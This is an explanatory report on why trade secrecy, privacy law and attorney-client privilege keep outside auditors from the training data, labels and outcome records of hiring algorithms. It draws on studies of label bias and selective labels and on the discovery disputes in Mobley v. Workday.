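# Trade Secrecy and Privacy as Barriers to Auditing Hiring Algorithms

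## What do hiring algorithms learn from, and who audits them?

Hiring algorithms are computer programs that score, rank or reject job applicants. Employers use them mainly in the early rounds of recruitment, when more applications arrive than a recruiter can read. Many derive their scoring rules from records of earlier applicants, so discrimination in those records can lead to discrimination in the scores. US and EU law forbids discrimination in hiring, but outsiders face two obstacles when they try to check for it. Companies usually treat the records as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The records also contain personal data about applicants and employees, which privacy law protects.

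Automated hiring involves at least three parties: the applicant, the employer, and the vendor, which makes the hiring software and sells it to the employer. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) gives HireVue as an example of a vendor and Unilever as an example of an employer. Much of the software's appeal is its speed. Hilton reported that HireVue's software cut its hiring process from six weeks to five days. Vendors also argue that software is fairer than recruiters, and there is evidence that recruiters discriminate. In 476 hiring tests in Washington and Chicago in 1990, cited in the paper, the white candidate got further than an equally qualified black candidate about one time in five.

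### From application to rejection

An applicant-tracking system is software that employers use to receive, store, sort and decide on job applications. The simplest ones are databases with a status field for each applicant. Screening tools are built into these systems or connect to them, and they differ in how much they have learned from data and whose data they learned from.

A knockout question involves no learning. The employer asks, for example, whether the applicant has a driving licence, and the software rejects everyone who answers no, so an auditor who knows the question knows the whole rule. Some chatbots do the same in conversation, according to *Select Issues* (2023), the guidance on hiring software from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC is the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination.

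Skill-matching software extracts skills from the job posting and the résumé and grades the overlap. Workday's Candidate Skills Match, for instance, returns grades from "strong" to "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). A matcher may use machine learning to recognise that "bookkeeping" and "accounts" are related without having processed any record of who got hired.

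To train a hiring model on past decisions, developers give a learning program records of earlier applicants and what happened to each one. The program finds the combination of characteristics that best predicts the outcome. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, which may be too complicated to write down.

Employers and vendors now also screen résumés with general language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, most of it unrelated to hiring. The user supplies the job description, the résumé and written instructions, and the model returns a score or a shortlist. The score may not be based on any hiring records. An auditor would want the instructions and the exact version of the model, and the model often comes from a company other than the employer or vendor.

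Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021) point out in *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* that companies usually run a chain of tools, each using the previous one's output. A résumé ranker that treats men and women identically cannot consider women who never applied because an earlier advertising tool did not show them the job, and an audit of the ranker alone would find nothing wrong.

The example of one applicant for a job as an insurance claims handler shows what records this leaves. She uploads a résumé and fills in a form. A parser converts the résumé into features, which are separate facts that a model can use, such as four years' experience, one certificate and a nine-month gap between jobs. The model converts the features into a score, perhaps 41 out of 100. A recruiter opens the list of applicants, sorted by score, reads the top thirty and rejects the rest in one click. Another employer might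 set a cut-off of 50 and have the system send the rejection automatically. Either way, the system stores a decision beside her name.

The outcome log records who applied, what score each person got and what the employer decided. If the employer asked about race, sex or disability, the log also includes those answers, often in a separate file. A rejected applicant gets an email, and a year later the vendor may use the log, including her rejection, to train the next version of the model.

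### Training data and labels

Training data are the past records from which a model learned to score applicants. Each record has a label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as "advanced to interview". Labelling criteria are the rules or judgements someone used to assign the labels. The label determines what a score means, so a model trained to predict "advanced to interview" estimates the chance that past recruiters would have advanced an applicant. That chance may have little to do with how well the applicant would do the job.

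| Label | Who supplies it | Usual criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Hired or not hired | The employer, from its applicant-tracking system | The employer made an offer and the applicant accepted |
| Advanced or rejected | Recruiters and hiring managers | Individual judgement, often with no written reason |
| Performance rating | The employee's supervisor, or sales and productivity records | An appraisal form or a numerical target |
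| Tenure | The employer's payroll records | The employee stayed for a set period, such as a year |
| Interview rating | Psychologists or trained raters whom the vendor or employer engages | A scoring guide for qualities such as clear communication |

Every applicant who received a hiring decision has a label for it, but only people the employer hired can have a performance rating or a length of service. Interview raters normally work from a guide, which an auditor could read. Recruiters who click "reject" often leave no reason, so their criteria may never have been written down, in which case full access to the files would not reveal them. The records are also scattered, since most labels come from the employer, while the vendor generally builds the model and knows which records went into it.

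### The external auditors

An external auditor is anyone outside the vendor and the employer who tests the system. The term covers people with quite different aims.

Audit firms are paid, usually by the vendor or the employer, to establish that a tool meets a stated standard. Sloane and colleagues found that the developer often fixes the scope of these audits in advance, and that most cover only bias by race, sex and other legally protected categories. They want auditors to also check whether the tool measures anything real. Software that infers trustworthiness from facial expressions could be worthless even if it passed men and women at identical rates, and a bias audit would not detect the problem.

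Academic researchers look for findings that hold beyond one company and that others can repeat. In a well-known 2018 study outside hiring, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran a black-box test of commercial face-analysis software, using only inputs and outputs without seeing the model or its data. They found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women. They could run this test because they had access to the products. When Costa and colleagues looked at popular hiring vendors in 2020, they found none that gave the public access to its algorithms.

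Journalists try to show what a particular company did. Reuters revealed in 2018 that Amazon had built and scrapped an experimental résumé screener that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Costa and colleagues presume that the reporters had a source inside the company. Outsiders could not have tested the tool because Amazon never sold it.

Regulators have to show that someone broke a specific law, and they can often compel others to produce records. An expert witness in a lawsuit has the narrowest task, which is to prove or rebut a claim about a particular practice, period and set of applicants. The expert's access depends on discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other and from third parties.

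### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Much of this auditing relies on the legal concept of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. It differs from disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where an employer had required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. European Union law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination.

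A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

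Each step requires different records. Measuring impact requires outcome logs matched with demographic data. Assessing job-relatedness requires records of how the tool was built and what its scores predict. The vendor's development files may contain evidence of alternatives, because developers tend to produce several versions of similar accuracy when building a model. The EEOC warned in 2023 that not choosing a less discriminatory version could itself create liability. It also told employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor had wrongly assured them that it had no disparate impact, which gives employers their own reason to examine the tool.

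The usual measure of impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In the EEOC's example, 80 white and 40 black applicants take a test scored by an algorithm, and 48 white and 12 black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio for black applicants is 0.5.

- White selection rate: 48 / 80 = 60%
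- Black selection rate: 12 / 40 = 30%
- Impact ratio: 30 / 60 = 50%

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 80% counts as evidence of disparate impact, so this test fails. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted with three other federal agencies.

The guidelines treat the threshold as rough. A small sample can fail by chance: if five of ten men and three of ten women advance, the ratio is 60%, but one more woman would raise it to exactly 80%. The opposite problem is more serious for software. A tool that screens a hundred thousand people can pass with a ratio of 96% even though chance could hardly explain the gap. Under the EEOC's text, smaller gaps therefore also count as evidence when they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

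Under the guidelines, the agencies ordinarily do not examine the separate components of a hiring process that shows no adverse impact as a whole, so a biased tool can escape attention if another step offsets its effect. If an employer has kept no impact data and has unusually few workers from the group in question, the agencies may infer an adverse impact.

### The federal retreat since 2025

The federal government has since turned against the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then stopped investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The commission's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected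 that employers were increasingly using AI tools with built-in biases to make employment decisions at the same time.

In June 2026 the Justice Department went further. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will adjust those results by race, which is itself discrimination. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had outperformed the others. Under the office's reading, disparate impact matters only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination, and selection procedures are presumed to be job-related.

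*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older view. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued the 2023 guidance, argues that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can explain. Her warning is a strong point against the presumption of job-relatedness, at least for software, because a judge can read the questions on an aptitude test but may find nothing comparable in a trained model. A court would also have to reconcile the presumption with the 1991 statute, which makes the employer prove that the practice is job-related.

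The opinion would also affect access to records. The Office of Legal Counsel wants plaintiffs to show "both at the pleading stage and beyond" that the specific practice caused the disparity. Because pleading comes before most discovery, applicants would have to isolate a tool's effect before they could demand the records that reveal it.

So far this is only the executive branch's position. CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* explains that such opinions bind federal agencies but not judges. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. Age claims are separate because they arise under a different statute. The guidelines never covered them, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly declined to address them.

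The four-fifths rule is still in effect but may soon be rescinded. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported a plan to rescind the EEOC's interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule had been reported by early December. Rescission would remove a federal benchmark but leave the statute unchanged. Courts have already treated the 80% threshold as a rule of thumb, and they could keep using it or favor tests of statistical significance.

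Changes to the record-keeping rules may matter more to auditors. A separate EEOC plan would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also proposed to abolish the EEO-1, an annual report in which larger private employers count their workers by job category, race and sex. The EEO-1 leaves out rejected applicants, so auditors can't use it to calculate an impact ratio. They can calculate one from selection records, but an employer that stops keeping those records will have none to show an auditor, even if trade secrecy and privacy law would allow it to share them.

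## What can an auditor learn only from training data and labels?

An impact ratio shows that a tool passes people from one group at a lower rate, but not why. The cause is often in the training data, and different causes need different fixes. Past recruiters may have rejected good applicants from the group, which makes the labels biased. The employer may have performance data only for the people it hired, a problem called selective labels. The data may also include so few people from the group, or none at all, that the model learned little about it.

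### Two groups with equal talent

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and 300 in each group could do it well. Recruiters advance 270 of the suitable people from A but only 180 from B. They advance none of the unsuitable applicants. A vendor trains a model on these decisions, and the model copies them perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
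| Suitable applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Applicants the model selects | 270 | 180 |
| Selection rate | 27% | 18% |
| Errors, judged by the labels | 0 | 0 |
| Share of suitable applicants the model finds | 90% | 60% |

The impact ratio is 18 / 27, or 0.67, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. But if the vendor checks the model's accuracy in each group, it finds no errors, because it is comparing the model's output with the same decisions used to train the model. The vendor's results therefore omit the 120 suitable people the model misses in group B and the 30 it misses in group A.

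The outcome log is also consistent with a different explanation. If group B had only 200 suitable applicants and the recruiters found 90% of them, as they did in group A, they would again have advanced 180. The ratio would still be 0.67 and the model would still match its labels. But the employer would have a much better defence, because its recruiters would have been equally good at finding suitable applicants in both groups.

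Suppose the vendor wants to raise the ratio to 1.0 by selecting 270 people from B. Its model treats all 820 people the recruiters turned down as rejects, so the vendor draws the extra 90 at random.

- Suitable people among the 820: 300 − 180 = 120
- Suitable people in the random draw, on average: 90 × 120 / 820 ≈ 13
- Suitable share of those selected from B: (180 + 13) / 270 ≈ 72%

The ratio is now 1.0, but only about 72% of the people selected from B are suitable, against 100% from A. Managers may conclude that people from B are worse at the job, and a later model trained on performance could score them lower too. If the vendor had paid someone to reread the 820 applications, it could have filled the 90 places from the 120 good applicants the recruiters missed. The ratio would also have been 1.0, so an auditor can't tell from it which repair the vendor chose.

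### Where biased labels come from

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reviews studies of recruiters like those in the example, who rated otherwise identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's apparent sex, race or age. Training a model on such decisions treats them as correct answers.

Labels can also disadvantage a group even when they are based on accurate records. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, they will get worse labels even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways. An auditor who knew the labelling criteria would spot the problem quickly, but one who saw only scores would have little reason to consider punctuality.

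*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) measures how much bias passes from labels into a model by adding a known amount of bias to real evaluations. The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. Treating those scores as the truth, they raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by random amounts averaging between 0 and 2.5 points. They then trained models on the altered scores and admitted the top-ranked fifth of applicants. As the added bias increased, the average true score of the admitted class fell, and so did the share of women, which was effectively zero at 2.5 points.

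The researchers had left gender out of the data, but the models could infer it from the application texts. Given two randomly chosen applications, one from a man and one from a woman, a separate model identified which was which 99.6% of the time. After the researchers neutralised names, pronouns and similar cues, it was still right 81.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Isley and colleagues compared models that used the full texts with models restricted to 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses. The full-text models predicted the biased scores better but the original scores worse. An auditor who had only the biased scores would have picked the wrong model, and anyone who audits a tool against the vendor's own labels risks the same mistake. Real recruiters' bias is probably less regular than a fixed bonus for men, so these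 effects may differ in size in hiring.

### Selective labels

A vendor can avoid copying recruiters' opinions by training on job performance instead, but then applicants the employer rejected have no labels. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) described this problem as having received little systematic study, and researchers are still working on it.

A company may be able to observe the work of only a small share of its applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020; published in a journal in 2026) uses data from a Fortune 500 company's recruiting for professional jobs. According to MIT Sloan, the company received nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months and rejected roughly 95% at the résumé screen. Of those who passed the screen, 10% accepted a job offer. The company could therefore have observed the work of about 450 people, or one applicant in 200.

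When a model learns only from the people it accepts, its predictions can become more confident without getting any better. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which the model accepts only people with a certain feature, and all of them succeed. The new data don't show how the rejected people would have done, and because they contain no failures, retraining pushes the weight on that feature to the highest value the designers allow.

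Li and colleagues tested a way out of this loop. Their algorithm gives extra credit to applicants from groups the company knows little about, to learn how they do. They compared it with ordinary algorithms that learn only from past selections. In an early version of the results, the ordinary algorithms improved hiring rates but cut Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews to under 5%.

Selective labels can also reverse a bias. If a manager holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones, a model trained to predict who got hired will learn the double standard. But if the label is productivity, the few Black employees will look unusually good, because they had to meet a higher standard to be hired. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows mathematically that in this case a more biased manager produces an algorithm that favours Black applicants more. This reversal happens only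 if the manager relied on something missing from the data, such as an impression from an interview. An auditor who doesn't know the label therefore can't infer the direction of past discrimination from a gap in scores.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that auditors can compare selection rates without knowing how anyone would have performed. To compare how many good applicants the tool misses in each group, they need outcomes for rejected people. Another model could predict those outcomes, but it too would have to learn from people the employer accepted. Access to the training data would show an auditor how many outcomes are missing but would not supply them, because nobody rated the work of people who never got the job.

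### Missing and thinly represented groups

A model can be wrong about many people in a small group and still have high overall accuracy. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 training records and only 200 come from people over 60. A model that is wrong about half of those 200 and right about everyone else is 99% accurate.

Missing records do more harm when they are a group's successes. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models this by randomly discarding some of one group's positive examples and keeping all the negative ones. Suppose 100 people from group B have résumés that are identical in the features the model uses, and 60 of them are suitable. A model that must give them all the same answer makes the fewest errors by accepting them. If only a third of the suitable people's records remain, the training data contain 20 suitable and 40 unsuitable people, all correctly labelled, and rejecting everyone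 now gives the fewest errors on those data.

An auditor could find signs of both problems by counting records by group and label, if the vendor knows the applicants' demographics. The count wouldn't prove that successes were missing from the data, since a low success rate could also be genuine. To show that records were missing, the auditor would have to compare the training data with a fuller source, such as the employer's original list of applicants. The auditor needs to know this because relabelling can't restore missing records.

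### Amazon's résumé models

The scrapped Amazon screener is the best-known example of biased hiring software, and outsiders still can't say which of these faults it had. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. Amazon's team started in 2014 and built 500 models, each for particular jobs and locations. It trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The résumés spanned ten years and came mostly from men.

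By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models did not treat men and women applying for technical jobs neutrally. The models penalised the word "women's", marked down graduates of two women's colleges, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

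The usual explanation is that Amazon's past hiring decisions were biased. The low number of women in the data could also have contributed. Isley and colleagues suggest that the models may also have lacked some job-relevant information correlated with gender and used gendered words as a substitute. They saw this effect in their own admissions data. Even with the original scores as labels, their model scored an application 0.67 points lower when they edited it to read as a man's. The difference almost vanished when they gave a model richer information about the applicants.

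Better labels would not have fixed that fault, so Amazon's engineers would have needed to know which problem they had. The public doesn't know what the models were learning to predict. Dastin describes the training data as résumés submitted to Amazon, but Costa and colleagues describe them as records of its existing workforce. Rejected women may appear with a negative label if the data were submitted résumés, but they are absent if the data were workforce records.

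### Cost as a stand-in for need

Health care offers a much clearer case because the researchers knew the label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that identifies patients who need extra care, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race, but at the score that automatically qualified patients for the care programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 conditions against 3.8).

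The software was meant to find sick patients, but its label was the next year's medical spending. The scores looked fair when judged by spending, since Black patients at the median score cost $5,147 and white patients cost $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how sick they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the health gap between Black and white patients at each score would raise the Black share of automatically qualified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

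They then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of those ranked highest-risk when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on nearly 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

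This is the strongest evidence that access to the label can help auditors fix a problem as well as report it. But the researchers also needed diagnoses and laboratory results, which gave them a measure of health independent of spending. Employers rarely have anything comparable. *Decision Traces* (2026) observes that hiring systems typically analyse résumés without linking them to later job performance, and a supervisor's rating of that performance may be as biased as a recruiter's decision.

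Obermeyer and colleagues did the whole analysis with data from the hospital that used the software, without contacting the manufacturer. An employer that knows what its vendor's model predicts, and keeps its own records of applicants and their later work, might be able to support a similar audit.

### The case against needing training data

Auditors can test for disparate impact without any of these records, because it is measured from outcomes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. Every racial group cleared the four-fifths threshold when all the applications were pooled. When each position was analysed separately, 10.62% of positions showed a statistically significant adverse impact on Black applicants.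 The analysis required scores, outcomes and self-reported race, but no training data.

Training records might have wrongly reassured an auditor. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before releasing it. In an earlier study, which the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. But actual applicants may differ from the people in a vendor's data, and employers choose how to use the scores. Some of pymetrics's clients saw applicants sorted into three categories, and others into five. Training records would not show such choices, or whether the vendor had since changed the model.

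An employer that screens résumés with a general language model may have no hiring labels to disclose. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested such models on pairs of invented résumés, adding or removing qualifications so that they knew which applicant in each pair was better. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the better applicant in 96% of pairs. The test needs no hiring records, and an auditor can repeat it for new job descriptions. But it assumes that the listed qualifications matter for the job, and the researchers warn that a high score is not enough to show that a model works in practice.

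These are good reasons not to delay every audit until the training data is available. They are weaker once someone has found a disparity and wants to know whether the employer can justify it. Bommasani and colleagues accept that adverse impact alone can justify opening an investigation, but they could not tell whether the models chose good workers or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Both questions are central to a disparate-impact case under Title VII.

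For each client, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The model therefore learned how the current staff differed from other people who had played the games. Whether those differences relate to good work depends on which employees the client picked. An auditor could not determine that from applicants' outcome logs, however many applications they covered.

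### Matching records to audit questions

| Audit question | Records that help most | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Do groups pass at different rates? | Outcome logs and demographic data | The cause of the difference |
| What does a score mean? | The label and the labelling criteria | Whether the label reflects good work |
| Did recruiters undervalue one group? | Labels, plus the original applications for independent raters to reread | What recruiters saw or heard but did not record |
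| Did the model see enough of each group? | Counts of training records by group and label | Who never applied |
| Was there a less discriminatory model? | Training data, earlier versions and test results | Performance on future applicants |
| How does the tool behave now? | Tests of the current version and recent outcome logs | How it will behave after an update |
| Would rejected applicants have done well? | Usually none | Their performance in the job |

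An employer could begin to answer the last question by interviewing a small random sample of low-scoring applicants and recording how those it hires perform. This would take interview time and probably lead to some poor hires. At a company that hires one applicant in 200, collecting enough results to compare groups might also take years.

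## Why do auditors rarely obtain these records?

Most of the records an auditor would want do exist, but companies have no general duty to show them to outsiders. A court can order a company to disclose records, but only those that it still has and controls and that attorney-client privilege does not protect. The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* has tested all these limits, and its public record shows in unusual detail what happens when applicants demand such records from a vendor.

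### Asking without a lawsuit

Costa and colleagues noted in 2020 that no law required employers to disclose how they used hiring tools. Some newer laws require notices or published audit summaries, and EU law lets applicants see data about themselves. But researchers and journalists still have no general right to see a vendor's training data.

Government records are easier to get because open-records laws don't apply to a private employer's outcome logs. Costa and colleagues describe how the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its reporters used Florida's open-records law to request the scores of all 18,610 people the software had assessed in 2013 and 2014.

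An outsider therefore usually needs the vendor's permission, and the vendor has little reason to give it. A good result would add little to what the vendor already claims in its marketing, while a bad one could become evidence in a disparate-impact case, where good intentions are no defence. Giving outsiders access could also break promises of confidentiality to customers.

Regulators don't need permission to obtain these records, but they might not be using their powers. Workday's *Transparency Report* lists no subpoenas, search warrants or court orders from government agencies for its customers' data between May and October 2025. The report would not count requests that agencies made directly to employers.

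### What vendors promise employers

The contract between a vendor and an employer determines who may release the applicants' records. Under Workday's standard contract, the Master Subscription Agreement, the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content", as quoted in CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Workday keeps each customer's data in a separate part of its system. According to Favro's *AI Governance*, Workday promises to keep the data confidential unless the law requires disclosure, and the customer can ask a court to block a disclosure.

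Employers have good reasons to want these terms. Applications contain home addresses, work histories and sometimes health information, and many employers share a vendor with companies that compete for the same staff. A vendor that could open its customers' files at will would soon lose customers. Workday calls itself a "processor" of this content, the privacy-law term for a company that handles data on someone else's behalf.

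The same terms make an audit harder by separating information about the model from records of its results. The vendor can't freely share what happened to applicants, and the employer can share its outcome logs but may know little about the model. CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, tells them to negotiate for access to their own scoring data and any bias test results before they sign a contract, so employers evidently can't count on getting either by default. An auditor working for one employer may therefore never see the vendor's tests, and an auditor working for the vendor may need the consent of hundreds of employers to learn how the tool performs in use.

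### The lawsuit against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. He claims that Workday's screening software disadvantages applicants because of their race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers decide whom to reject.

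Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let his disparate-impact claims continue. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, she relied on the number of rejections, their timing (some arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application), and his allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. Mobley had seen the rejection emails, but he had to make the allegation about training data without access to the data.

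Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim in May 2025, which allowed other applicants over 40 to join. The plaintiffs then had to get evidence, and the table lists the main requests, Workday's arguments, and the court's decisions.

| Records the plaintiffs wanted | Workday's argument | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership of the people in its bias-evaluation data | No such data exists | Denied the request in May 2025 |
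| Documents on how its tools are used and developed | The two sides disagreed about whether they had discussed the requests | Made no decision in May 2025 |
| List of customers | Disclosure would harm its customers and its market position | Ordered Workday in August 2025 to give a list of AI users to an outside administrator, once the two sides had hired one; the plaintiffs had a customer list by October |
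| Bias-testing data, code and results | Attorney-client privilege | Denied the request in May 2026 |
| Customers' applicant data | The customers own and control it | Denied the request in May 2026 |
| Workday's own workforce filings | Irrelevant and burdensome | Ordered Workday to produce them in May 2026 |

### Data that did not exist

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, made the first of these decisions on 19 May 2025 (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The plaintiffs had asked for the group membership of the people in the data Workday used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists". Beeler accepted this and therefore denied the request.

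Calculating an impact ratio requires data on group membership, so it is unclear how Workday ran the bias tests it later described to the court. Workday's two statements could both be true, because the request covered only certain models and testers can estimate race or sex from names when nobody has recorded it. But the court did not examine this question, and the tests that might answer it are now privileged.

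The plaintiffs also wanted several companies' "applicant flow data", which show who applied and how far each person got. Workday said that it did not own these records and that producing them might violate privacy laws. It also claimed privilege over its internal audits. Beeler asked for further written arguments on both points.

She did not rule on the requests for documents about how Workday's tools are used and developed, because the two sides disagreed about whether they had already tried to settle the matter themselves. These requests probably came closest to the training data and labelling criteria. None of the later rulings discussed here deals with them.

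### The customer list

Workday's clearest argument from commercial secrecy was about the names of its customers. The plaintiffs proposed that people wanting to join the case pick the employers they had applied to from a list of Workday's customers. HR Dive reported that Workday objected, saying this would be "unfairly prejudicial" to its customers and could affect its "competitive positioning in the marketplace". The concern is reasonable, because a competitor could use the list to find sales prospects, and the employers on it could expect bad publicity or a subpoena.

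In her *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) of 26 August, Lin acknowledged that disclosure could harm Workday even if the list did not show which customers had switched on the AI features. To avoid that harm, her *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025), issued two days later, required applicants to type in the employers' names from memory. An outside administrator would check their answers against a list from Workday of employers that had used its AI features since September 2020. Workday had to pay for the manual matching because it had asked for this arrangement.

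The order did not decide whether the plaintiffs would also get the list. Workday gave them a customer list on 7 October 2025, less than six weeks later. Here, commercial secrecy delayed the information and changed how it was released, but did not keep it from the plaintiffs.

The sign-up form also partly addressed the privacy problem by letting applicants consent to employers sharing everything they held about the application with both sides, for use only in the lawsuit. This consent covers only people who join. To show that a tool disadvantages people over 40, an expert also needs records of younger applicants, who have no reason to fill in the form.

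The evidence was missing partly because the plaintiffs' lawyers were slow to seek it and to review what they had. By mid-January 2026 they had not sent any subpoenas to employers, according to the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). They had apparently left whole volumes of Workday's documents unopened for months, and they had never filed the written arguments that Beeler requested in May. Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". Workday had not finished producing documents either, and the plaintiffs said its list of privileged material had arrived only a few days earlier.

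### Bias tests and attorney-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, but it normally doesn't protect the facts they discuss. For example, a company can't hide its payroll records by emailing them to a lawyer. In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data, code and results. They argued that these were facts and engineering work, and that regulations had dictated how Workday ran the tests.

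Beeler ruled against them on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report three reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests, the tests were meant to inform legal advice rather than serve a business purpose, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. An in-house lawyer had described the arrangement in a sworn statement. Workday had also limited access to people who needed the material for legal advice.

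Favro reports that Beeler found the tests had "probative value" even if they were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact. Privilege, unlike trade secrecy, can keep relevant evidence out of a case. A judge can order a company to show a trade secret to the other side's experts under a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and how they may use it. Promising confidentiality would not normally be enough to get privileged material.

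The ruling depends on a distinction between raw data and a lawyer's selection from it. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that Beeler relied on *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 case about statistical analysis. In that case, the raw data were not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it were, because they could reveal the lawyer's thinking. Under this reasoning, if a vendor's lawyer picks 10,000 applications from three employers and has a data scientist compare the scores of men and women, the selected set, the code and the comparison are privileged, but the original applications are not.

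The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up its privilege. They said it had advertised its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" and had shown 2023 test data for its Spotlight tool to an external auditor. They alleged that it had failed to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024. Beeler was not persuaded. She held that Workday had mentioned the tests outside the lawsuit, in the fact sheet, but had not used them to defend itself in court.

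A reasonable argument for this result is that a company might stop testing if it had to give every internal test to its next opponent. Lawyers also need to know about a disparity before they can advise a client to fix it, and applicants benefit if the client does so. But Workday can tell customers that it tests for bias while nobody outside the company can check the results. A vendor could also run one set of tests for publication and another for its lawyers. Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, recommends keeping legal testing separate from compliance testing. Readers of a published audit then cannot tell whether a private test reached a different result.

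But the privilege has limits. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company risks losing it by using favourable test results in its defence. Tests run to meet a legal requirement are also harder to protect, so laws that require routine audits could weaken future claims of privilege. Beeler's ruling does not bind other courts.

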